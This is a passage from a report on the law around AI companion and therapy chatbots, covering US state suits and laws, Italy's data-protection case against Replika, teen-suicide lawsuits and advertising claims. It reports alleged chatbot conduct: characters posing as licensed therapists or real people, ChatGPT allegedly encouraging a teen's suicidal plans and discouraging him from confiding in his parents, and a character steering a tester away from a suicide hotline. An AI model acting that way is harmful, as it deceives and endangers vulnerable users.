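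Texas has asked the court to order OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. OpenAI did not immediately comment. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, who owns a competing chatbot, is funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. His funding is a reason to read the state's press releases with caution, but it doesn't show that the allegations are false.

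| Action | Main legal theory | Latest public step found |
|---|---|---|
| Texas inquiry into Meta and Character.AI | False professional status; possibly unsupported benefit | Investigation opened, August 2025 |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | False safety claim; unfair design | Unredacted complaint, October 2026 |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI | Unlicensed practice | Action filed, May 2026 |
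| Florida against OpenAI | False safety claim; unfair design | Request to halt development, September 2026 |
| Eight states against OpenAI | False safety claim; harm to children | Suits filed, October 2026 |
| Texas against OpenAI | False claims of safety and human emotion; failure to protect children | Suit filed, October 2026 |

None of these suits depends mainly on the absence of a research trial showing that a chatbot helps people. One reason may be the choice of defendants, since OpenAI promises much less about loneliness than specialist companion companies do. The specialist companies behind Replika, Chai and Nomi all received a letter from 44 attorneys general in August 2025, but it was about sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). A child's death or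 a false licence is also easier to explain to a judge than a badly chosen control group. The advocacy groups' complaint about Replika remains the clearest attempt to challenge a company over missing evidence.

### State laws on AI therapy and companions

Several states have passed laws aimed specifically at these products. In the form in which the states first enacted them, the main ones work as follows:

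| Law | What it requires | Does it require evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 (2025) | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may not conduct it or make treatment decisions alone | No, and good evidence doesn't lift the ban |
| Nevada, AB 406 (2025) | Sellers may not claim that AI can provide professional mental health care | No, and good evidence doesn't lift the ban |
| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; limits on advertising and on sharing users' data | Only if the seller wants a particular legal defence |
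| New York, companion law (2025) | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human; a protocol for suicidal users | No |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Disclosure, a published suicide protocol and extra protection for minors | Only about how the company measures suicidal thoughts |

The Illinois and Nevada laws treat AI therapy as a matter of professional licensing. Even if a large trial showed that a company's chatbot treated depression as well as a therapist did, the company could not sell it in Illinois as a stand-alone therapist. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a company can avoid the ban by making weaker claims, much as it can avoid device regulation. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

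Utah comes closest to asking for evidence. A company can gain some protection against a charge of unlicensed practice if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. Among other things, licensed therapists must have helped develop the chatbot, and the company must test it before release and regularly afterwards. The tests should ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. Proving this statistically could take thousands of users, but the law doesn't specify a trial. The standard also concerns risk rather than benefit, so a safe chatbot could qualify even if it didn't help its users.

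California and New York regulate AI companions whether or not the seller mentions mental health. Both states require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

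From July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. These reports could help researchers compare products, though a high number of referrals could mean either that an app attracts many troubled users or that it detects them well.

California also lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that users therefore don't have to wait for a regulator, and lists Connecticut's SB 5 as another law restricting companion platforms. A separate California law, AB 489, bars AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a healthcare licence. This ban covers most of the behaviour in the Consumer Federation's complaint.

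None of the laws in the table requires a seller to show that its companion reduces loneliness or improves mood. A company could follow California's and New York's rules, remind users every three hours that they are talking to software, and still advertise a benefit for which it has no evidence. Only the general law against deceptive advertising would prohibit that claim.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

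In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, but said the framework should not override child-safety protections.

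An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and none appears to have overridden the state laws on AI therapy and companions so far. The provisions that protect minors look the least likely to be overridden. Rules that apply to adults, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy, may be more vulnerable. The states' suits against OpenAI and Character.AI rely largely on consumer-protection laws that apply to all kinds of sellers, so those laws would probably survive an override aimed only at AI laws.

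## The Italian data protection authority's case against Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of Replika's users in Italy. Two years later it fined the company €5 million. The Garante noted Luka's claim that Replika improves people's mood, but did not decide whether it was true.

The case rests on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. The GDPR requires a company that handles personal data to have a lawful reason for each use, explain those uses clearly and build in suitable safeguards. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so an order to stop processing data in effect shuts the product down.

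### The emergency order

The case began with press reports that tests of Replika had revealed risks to children and emotionally fragile adults. The Garante then examined the app, which asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. Replika did not block people who said they were underage, and some of its replies were plainly unsuitable for children. Reviewers in the app stores had also complained about sexual content.

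Luka's age rules for Replika were inconsistent. The app stores rated the app as suitable for people over 17, but its terms of service let teenagers aged 13 to 17 use it with a parent's permission.

The president of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali signed the *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) alone, using a power for urgent cases that requires the full board's approval within 30 days. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and disobeying it would have been a crime.

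In its reasoning for the order, the Garante noted that Luka's website and the app stores presented Replika as able to improve mood and emotional wellbeing, for example by calming anxiety and teaching people to cope with stress. It concluded that these features could increase the risks to vulnerable people, because the features mostly act on a person's mood.

The Garante treated the promise as a sign that the product might be powerful enough to do harm, and did not ask Luka for evidence that it worked. An advertising regulator would reason in nearly the opposite way. The advocacy groups that complained to the FTC about Replika in 2025 did ask for evidence that it worked.

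### Luka's changes

By 3 March 2023 Luka had blocked access from Italy. It asked the Garante twice that spring to lift the order, listing changes that included a date-of-birth screen, a "cooling-off period" to stop rejected users from immediately entering a different one, and a new privacy policy. Luka had also limited sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February 2023. For Italy it proposed a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content, and argued that payment cards would provide a further age check.

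Users' Reddit posts became sadder after Replika removed erotic role-play, which suggests that changes like these can upset existing users. The removal came at about the time of the order, but it is unclear how far the order caused it. Still, a regulator that forces sudden changes to a companion should expect some users to be distressed.

On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to:

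- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered
- put an age screen on every registration page
- add the cooling-off period
- give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies

Luka replied on 14 July that it had met all six and would apply the measures in Italy when the service returned.

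### The three violations

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing, so the Garante relied on its own checks and the company's earlier letters. Its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) judges Luka's practices as they stood on 2 February 2023. Luka's later improvements affected what it still had to fix, but could not undo the violations.

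Luka's first violation was failing to properly identify its legal basis for using people's data. The GDPR allows six bases, including the person's consent, the need to carry out a contract with them, and the company's "legitimate interest", which must be weighed against the person's rights. Luka's privacy policy mentioned consent, the need to provide the service and a vague "otherwise authorized", but didn't link any of them to a particular use. It gave no basis for using data to develop the language model behind Replika.

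Luka later sent the Garante a risk assessment that named contract as the legal basis for the conversations and legitimate interest as the basis for developing the model. But the document had no date or signature, so it could not prove that Luka had chosen these bases before February 2023.

The Garante found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for processing users' data in time, and left open whether the bases Luka named later were valid. This finding is narrower than some news coverage suggested. *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (Pollina), for example, reported that Replika "lacked a legal basis" for the processing.

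The second violation was an inadequate privacy notice. Luka offered the app in Italy but provided the notice only in English. The notice didn't distinguish the data needed for a conversation from the data used to improve the model, state how long Luka kept either, or make clear that the app was for adults only. It also misled users by implying that Luka might make automated decisions with significant effects on them, which the company denied doing.

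The third violation was the lack of age checks. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that its mobile app had already blocked under-18s before the order, but the Garante found no age check at registration or during use. Because Luka said the service was for adults, any data it collected from children was unnecessary, which broke the GDPR's data minimisation rule.

The Garante considered this violation especially serious, partly because the foreign press had reported cases of self-harm linked to the chatbot, some of which had reached the courts. It did not investigate whether Replika had caused the self-harm, so the decision is not evidence that it did.

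The Garante dropped its charges about children's consent, reasoning that Luka had never offered Replika to minors and so did not need a legal basis for serving them. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 2023 order, in which the Garante noted that the terms of service let teenagers use the app with a parent's permission.

### Testing the age checks

Before issuing its decision, the Garante also tested the measures that Luka said it had introduced. Most had obvious gaps.

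| What Luka said it had introduced | What the Garante found |
|---|---|
| An age screen on every registration page | Users could later change their date of birth to show that they were under 18, and still keep access |
| A 24-hour cooling-off period | A rejected user could get in with private browsing and a different email address, even a fake one |
| Language analysis that makes users reconfirm their age if they identify themselves as minors | It worked only if the user said so unambiguously |
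| A way to flag inappropriate replies | It existed, but the Garante could not tell what happened after a user flagged something |

The first gap is the most surprising because a 15-year-old who lied to register could enter his real date of birth the next day and the app would keep talking to him, even though Luka now had a record of his age. The second gap matters because many teenagers know how to open a private browser window.

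These tests show that the checks could fail, but not how many children got through. The Garante did not estimate how many of Replika's Italian users were minors.

Luka had fixed some of the earlier problems. The February 2024 version of its privacy policy listed a legal basis for each use of data and said clearly that the app was for adults. But the policy was still only in English, gave no precise storage periods and could mislead users about transfers of their data to the United States. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the privacy policy and the age checks, and 60 days to report what it had done. Luka does not appear to have replied publicly to the test results.

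### The promise about mood in 2025

In the 2025 decision, the Garante mentions the promise to improve mood only in the introduction, where it describes the product. It does not repeat its earlier conclusion that such features could increase the risks to vulnerable people, and none of the three violations depends on the promise. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national authorities, doesn't mention the promise in its summary of the case, *AI*.

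The Garante did not decide whether Replika improves mood, reduces loneliness or calms anxiety, whether Luka had enough evidence to claim that it does, or whether the app does more good than harm. It cited no trial of Replika, and the randomised trial by Guingrich and Graziano came out only later in 2025. A competitor that cited the fine as proof that Replika doesn't work would therefore be making an unsupported claim.

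The published decision omits several passages, apparently including the explanation of the fine. The promise might have influenced the amount, but nothing in the public text suggests that it did.

### The fine and the appeal

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali announced the €5 million fine on 19 May 2025 in its press release *AI*. Luka could have halved the fine by paying within sixty days, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc*. Luka appears to have appealed instead, since the law firm CMS describes the fine as subject to ongoing appeal proceedings. No ruling appears to be public.

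According to a note on the decision, the Garante has suspended the extra penalty of publishing the order while the appeal is pending. It has still published most of the decision, but not as a penalty. The note doesn't say whether Luka has to pay the fine in the meantime.

In a similar case, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024, and OpenAI appealed. Rome's ordinary court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), held that the appeal automatically suspended an additional penalty, a public information campaign, but it suspended the fine only on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount.

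On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole OpenAI decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" system, a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, so the court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

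Luka raised a similar objection in May 2023, when it said it had staff in the Netherlands who helped make decisions about users' data. That would have put the Dutch authority in charge. The Garante rejected the argument because Luka named no Dutch company and supplied no documents, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The OpenAI ruling therefore helps Luka only if it can prove it had a Dutch establishment before April 2025.

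The ruling may not settle the matter either. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on *European Law Blog*, finds the court's reasoning on authority unpersuasive and suggests that the question may need to go to the EU's highest court.

Timing is another possible ground for appeal. The law firm Legance reports that in January 2026 Italy's Court of Cassation confirmed that a 120-day limit in the Garante's sanctions procedure is mandatory. In Luka's case, more than a year passed between the emergency order and the formal charges, and another year before the decision. Whether that breaks the limit depends on when the 120 days start, and it isn't publicly known whether Luka has argued that it does.

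The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali removed the OpenAI decision from its website after the judgment, according to the page for its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Replika decision is still online, with a note that an appeal is pending, which suggests that the case is still undecided.

### The inquiry into model training

When the Garante announced the fine, it also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka develops and trains the model behind Replika. It asked Luka what kinds of data it uses, how it assesses the risks, and whether it anonymizes the data. No result appears to be public.

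Luka had already described part of the process in 2023. It collected users' reactions to messages (such as "love" or "offensive"), their ratings of conversations as happy, neutral or sad, and short snippets of the chats for context. It then removed names, addresses and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets. Luka said it therefore did not use personal data to develop the model.

Whether that is correct depends on how well the process works. If a user writes that she is the only vet in a small town and has just lost a child, removing her name would not stop a neighbour from recognising her. The Garante also noted that Luka relied on legitimate interest in its risk assessment without explaining why that interest outweighed users' rights.

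The ratings could be useful to Luka, but like other satisfaction data they would not support a claim to reduce loneliness.

### What data-protection law can check

The main strength of data-protection law is that regulators can enforce it quickly, regardless of what the seller claims. Luka blocked Italian users within about a month of the order, whereas the FTC has taken no public action on the complaint about Replika since January 2025. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that OpenAI also responded quickly to a temporary Italian ban on ChatGPT in 2023, adding a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training within weeks. Those changes did not depend on the fine that the Rome court later annulled.

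An authority can issue temporary orders quickly because it doesn't have to prove its case first. Final decisions take much longer. The Garante issued its decision on Replika 26 months after its emergency order, and the appeal still appeared to be open more than a year after the decision.

The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, including what people tell a companion when they are distressed. Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific justification to use such data. Luka argued that users give this consent by bringing up these subjects themselves. This argument is weak because telling a chatbot about one's depression is not the same as agreeing to how a company will use the information. The Garante cited the rule on sensitive data in its 2023 order but left it out of the 2024 charges, so the case did not settle the point.

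Complying with data-protection law is not evidence that a product works. Luka could translate its privacy policy, state how long it keeps data and reliably exclude children without learning anything about whether Replika makes adults less lonely. An app with excellent trial results could also break the law by collecting children's data.

If a company relies on legitimate interest and argues that its use of intimate conversations helps users, an authority could probably ask for evidence of that benefit before weighing it against the risks to their privacy. The Garante might reach this question in its training inquiry, but it would be judging the company's reason for using data rather than its advertising. In Italy, false advertising is mainly the competition authority's responsibility.

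## Lawsuits over teenage users

Private individuals can also sue chatbot companies, and the best-known cases concern teenagers who died by suicide. The families have to show that a chatbot harmed their child, which is usually harder than showing that a company lacked evidence for an advertising claim. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided any of these cases.

### What a family has to prove

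Most of the suits combine several legal claims:

| Claim | What the family has to prove |
|---|---|
| Design defect | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury |
| Failure to warn | The company did not warn of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the injury |
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care, took too little care and so caused the injury |
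| Deceptive practice | The company misled the user, who suffered a loss as a result |

The FTC can challenge an unsupported benefit claim even if nobody was hurt. In a family's suit over a teenager's death, the injury and its cause are central, and evidence of benefit hardly matters. A company could lose despite an excellent clinical trial showing that its app reduces loneliness, because an app that helps most people can still harm one of them. Even without such a trial, it could win if the family couldn't prove what caused the death.

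The family must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose heavy use of a companion app raised the risk of a suicide attempt from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The app would then account for one in three attempts among heavy users, so the chance that it caused any particular attempt would be about 33%, and a family with no other evidence would lose. That chance would pass 50% only if heavy use more than doubled the risk. Some US courts have reasoned this way about drugs and chemicals.

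Nobody has measured such a risk for companion apps, and the existing trials are far too small to do so. Families therefore rely on evidence about the individual user, above all the chat logs.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in October 2024. The court's *Order* (2025) sets out her allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

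Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. Garcia alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. He mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some conversations were romantic or sexual. He also talked to a character presented as a "licensed CBT therapist". His parents took him to a human therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. Setzer died by suicide on 28 February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

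At a trial, both sides could have used the therapist's account. Garcia could have argued that her son's decline began after he downloaded the app. The company could have pointed to the diagnosis and to social media as other possible causes.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. She dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, because the alleged conduct involved no physical contact and was directed at Garcia's son rather than at her. She let the negligence claim proceed because the company had allegedly released an app with foreseeable risks that it could control.

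The claims against Google relied partly on its own research. Garcia alleges that Character.AI's model originated at Google, which had refused to release an earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support the inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product.

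The deception claim is the most relevant to wellbeing claims. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that others posed as psychologists or therapists with expertise in particular treatments. Conway accepted both as examples of deceptive conduct. She noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters were licensed, but the claim survived because Garcia did allege that he thought the characters were real.

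Unlike a regulator, a private plaintiff has to show that the deception harmed a particular person. A customer who sued over the claim "reduces loneliness" would need to show that it misled and harmed her, and that the company had no evidence for it.

### Product liability and free speech

Character.AI argued that its app was a service, so product-liability law did not apply. US courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected product-liability claims over a violent video game and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver.

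Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app's design, not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. The defects Garcia alleged included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

The distinction between design and content is hard to apply to a chatbot. An age check is clearly design, and a single romantic reply looks like content. But Garcia also objected to humanlike mannerisms such as stuttering and "Uhm", which are design choices that appear as words. A court would face the same difficulty with a companion trained to seem hurt when users leave.

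Character.AI argued more broadly that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. AEI, a US think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed such suits against media companies, even where the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she said it had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how they were alike. She also cited a Supreme Court justice's doubts about whether an AI model's decisions express a human choice, and was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage".

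Conway did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got it wrong. The critics have a reasonable point, since a user can learn from a sentence or enjoy it whether or not a person wrote it. But even if the output is speech, that wouldn't obviously excuse a missing age check. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like Garcia's give families false hope. Other courts don't have to follow Conway's order, and the case settled before an appeals court decided whether she was right.

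Companies also sometimes rely on Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts had rejected this defence for chatbots. Garcia's case is not an example, because Conway's order addressed the First Amendment, not Section 230.

The free-speech argument is much weaker for advertising. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial adverts, so a seller could not use it to defend a deceptive promise on its website. It is less clear whether the First Amendment would protect the same promise if the chatbot made it during a conversation.

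### The other families and the settlement

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) made similar legal arguments under Texas law. Families in Colorado and New York filed suits in September 2025, and the Colorado case concerned the death of a 13-year-old girl.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. The ban does not prove that the earlier product was dangerous. Federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove a defect, because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements. Character.AI does not appear to have published any data on how its teenage users fared after losing their companions.

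In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits, including those over two teenagers' deaths, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). The terms are mostly undisclosed. Legal Newsline reports that Conway confirmed the dismissal of Garcia's case in an order on 7 January. But Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still described the settlement as pending in late February, when a law firm was claiming a share of the fees. Courts often close a case when the parties report a deal and let them reopen it if the deal fails. A final dismissal "with prejudice" would prevent Garcia from bringing the same claims again.

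### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the repayment of its debts or its sale. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company also mentioned "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits may have contributed, but there is little public evidence that they were the main cause.

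The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, which usually means the buyer does not take on the seller's past liabilities. A family that had not yet sued might therefore have to seek payment from what remained of the old company, alongside its other creditors.

The attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, DC, asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), the company had collected sensitive data through its chats, including chats with characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. People may tell a supposed therapist things they would not knowingly tell a company or its next owner. In November, Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract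 omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reported that the 48-page standard contract for bidders contained none of the officials' nine conditions. The court could still impose such conditions when approving a sale.

On 2 December the company announced two winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs offered more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The new owner would receive adults' accounts and chat histories but not under-18s' accounts or data. The court still had to approve the sales, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

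Withholding the teenagers' data addresses a privacy concern, but the announcement leaves open what will happen to those records. Families who sue later may need them as evidence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. They also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in them.

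The Raines' complaint makes seven claims, including design defect, failure to warn, negligence and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. That law covers deceptive business practices, but private plaintiffs can use it only to get back money or property and to seek a court order against the practice. Any damages for Adam's death therefore depend on the other claims.

The Raines argue that OpenAI already had a safer design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If this is true, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that intervening was technically impossible. It could still argue that abruptly ending a conversation might leave a suicidal person worse off, but assessing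 that claim would require clinical as well as engineering expertise.

In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around the safeguards and using ChatGPT without a parent's permission.

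Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, but a jury could still conclude that ChatGPT made things worse. The number of referrals is hard to interpret without the rest of the conversations, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and undermine that advice in the next. The argument about the terms of use depends partly on whether OpenAI could have foreseen that teenagers would ignore them.

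On 30 January 2026, a judge ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. The judge also paused the cases until the court system assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

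By July there were about two dozen suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No trial date or ruling on the Raines' main claims appears to be public.

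### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

Neither the settlements nor Conway's order establishes that Character.AI caused anyone's death. Companies may settle because they expect to lose, or to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the risk of a very large verdict. Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims. A company would also be wrong to cite the lack of a verdict as evidence that its chatbot is safe.

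The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots do harm, partly because lawyers tend to choose the cases with the most disturbing conversations. Those conversations can still show how safeguards fail, and a company could then test for the same failures in simulated chats.

Lawsuits can also uncover what a company knew. During discovery, each side has to give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Suppose a company privately tested its companion app, found no effect on loneliness and kept advertising that the app reduced it. If discovery uncovered the test, the company could no longer plausibly claim an honest mistake. But courts often let companies keep such documents confidential, and if the case settles before trial, the public may never see them.

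Companies have a reason not to study their products' risks, because plaintiffs could obtain the results through discovery and use them in court. But avoiding research is a poor defence, because a company can be negligent for missing a danger it should have found.

Marketing can provide evidence for a deception claim, especially if the product does the opposite of what its description promises. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes characters that offered "mental health support" but romanticised suicide. One acted offended when a tester wanted to seek human help and discouraged the tester from contacting a suicide hotline. To win damages, a family would still have to connect descriptions like these to what happened to their own child.

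A wellbeing claim could also help a family prove negligence. A company that advertises emotional support will find it hard to argue that distressed people's reliance on its chatbot was unforeseeable.

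## Wording the claim and keeping it true

A company with a good trial still has to turn the result into an advertising claim. It also has to keep that claim true, which is difficult when it may replace the model behind its chatbot within months.

### From a result to a sentence

In a hypothetical trial, a company randomly assigns 800 lonely adults to use its companion app or keep a journal, with 400 in each group. Everyone finishes. Both groups start with an average of 50 on the 20-to-80 UCLA Loneliness Scale, with a standard deviation of 10. After eight weeks, the app group averages 46 and the journal group 47.5.

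- The app's advantage is 47.5 − 46 = 1.5 points, an effect size of 0.15.
- The standard error (roughly how much the difference would vary if the company repeated the trial) is 10 × √(2/400), or about 0.71 points.
- The 95% interval is 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.71, or about 0.1 to 2.9 points.
- A randomly chosen app user would be less lonely than a randomly chosen journal-keeper about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the app made no difference.

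The result is only just statistically significant, and the top of the interval barely reaches the 2.86-point threshold for a meaningful difference used in the Hong Kong telephone trial. A trial of this size can reach significance only if the observed difference is at least about 1.4 points, so if the true benefit were 1 point, any significant result in the app's favour would exaggerate it.

| Wording | What readers will probably conclude | Does the trial support it? |
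|---|---|---|
| "Ends loneliness" | Users stop being lonely | No; the average user's score fell by only 4 points |
| "Clinically proven to reduce loneliness" | Scientists have established a benefit large enough to matter | No; the benefit may be too small to notice |
| "In an eight-week study of 800 lonely adults, average loneliness scores fell by 4 points with the app and 2.5 points with a journal, on a scale from 20 to 80. Many people may not notice a difference this small." | The app did slightly better than a journal in one study | Yes, if the rest of the advert promises no more |

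The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* requires a benefit to be clinically meaningful to consumers as well as statistically significant, so a significant result in the company's randomised trial is not enough on its own to justify "clinically proven". The company would have a much better case if the advantage had been 5 points and independent researchers had found the same in a second trial.

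The limited statement follows one of the FTC's examples, in which an advert for a slimming pill gives the average weight loss for both the pill and the placebo. Adding softer words to a stronger claim wouldn't be enough. The FTC considers "may" and "helps" inadequate qualifications, and warns that consumers tend to read "promising" or "preliminary" as praise.

Even the limited statement carries some risk, because readers may assume that a company would only advertise a result that matters. The company could check for this with a copy test. If a significant minority still take away a misleading claim, the FTC considers the disclosure insufficient, and the company should drop the statement.

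### The evidence file

Before the advert runs, the company should assemble a file that would let an outsider check the claim. It should contain:

- the exact claim, with the dates and places it appeared
- the product version, including the model, the instructions given to it, the memory design and the safety filters
- the trial's protocol and public registration, with the date of any later change
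- results for every outcome, and for every other trial of the product, including those that found no benefit
- harms in each group
- who paid for the trial, who analysed it and what financial ties they had
- the people to whom the result applies, and those the trial left out

Null results belong in the file because they can change what the favourable ones mean. In one FTC example, a brain-stimulation device improves one of eight measures of depression, but the researchers don't correct for testing so many, so the seller can't rely on that one result. The FTC also won't judge a study from an abstract. If the research hasn't been through rigorous peer review, the agency will often ask for the raw data.

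The record of harms may also affect the advert, because the FTC says sellers may need to disclose a significant safety concern even if they have made no promise about safety.

The product version is probably the easiest item to lose. *CARE-MH* (2026) could not fully reproduce earlier tests of mental health chatbots because developers had withdrawn some of the models, so it substituted newer ones. A company that rents its model could face the same problem, so it should save the chatbot's replies to a fixed set of test messages while the tested version is still available.

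### When the model changes

A trial tests one combination of model, instructions and memory design. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that traditional validation often assumes a fixed model, but providers release new versions and companies adjust their instructions. The chatbot on sale a year later may have little in common with the one tested, even if its name and advertising are the same.

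Makers of medical devices can handle this with a predetermined change control plan, agreed with the FDA in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for testing it, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

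The FDA recommends that a company's plan for changing its product include only a limited number of specific changes, which must stay within the product's intended use. "Switch to the best model available next year" would probably be too vague. If a significant change is missing from the plan or fails its test, the company will probably need a new application.

Most companion apps aren't regulated devices, so their makers don't need such a plan. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. But a seller can borrow the idea and decide in advance which changes need which evidence. No regulator appears to have set thresholds for wellbeing claims, so this division is only a suggestion:

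| Change | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix or new screen layout | Regression tests | The replies should stay the same |
| New model or rewritten instructions, with the same purpose and style | Regression tests and a bridging study | Users may respond differently in ways the tests miss |
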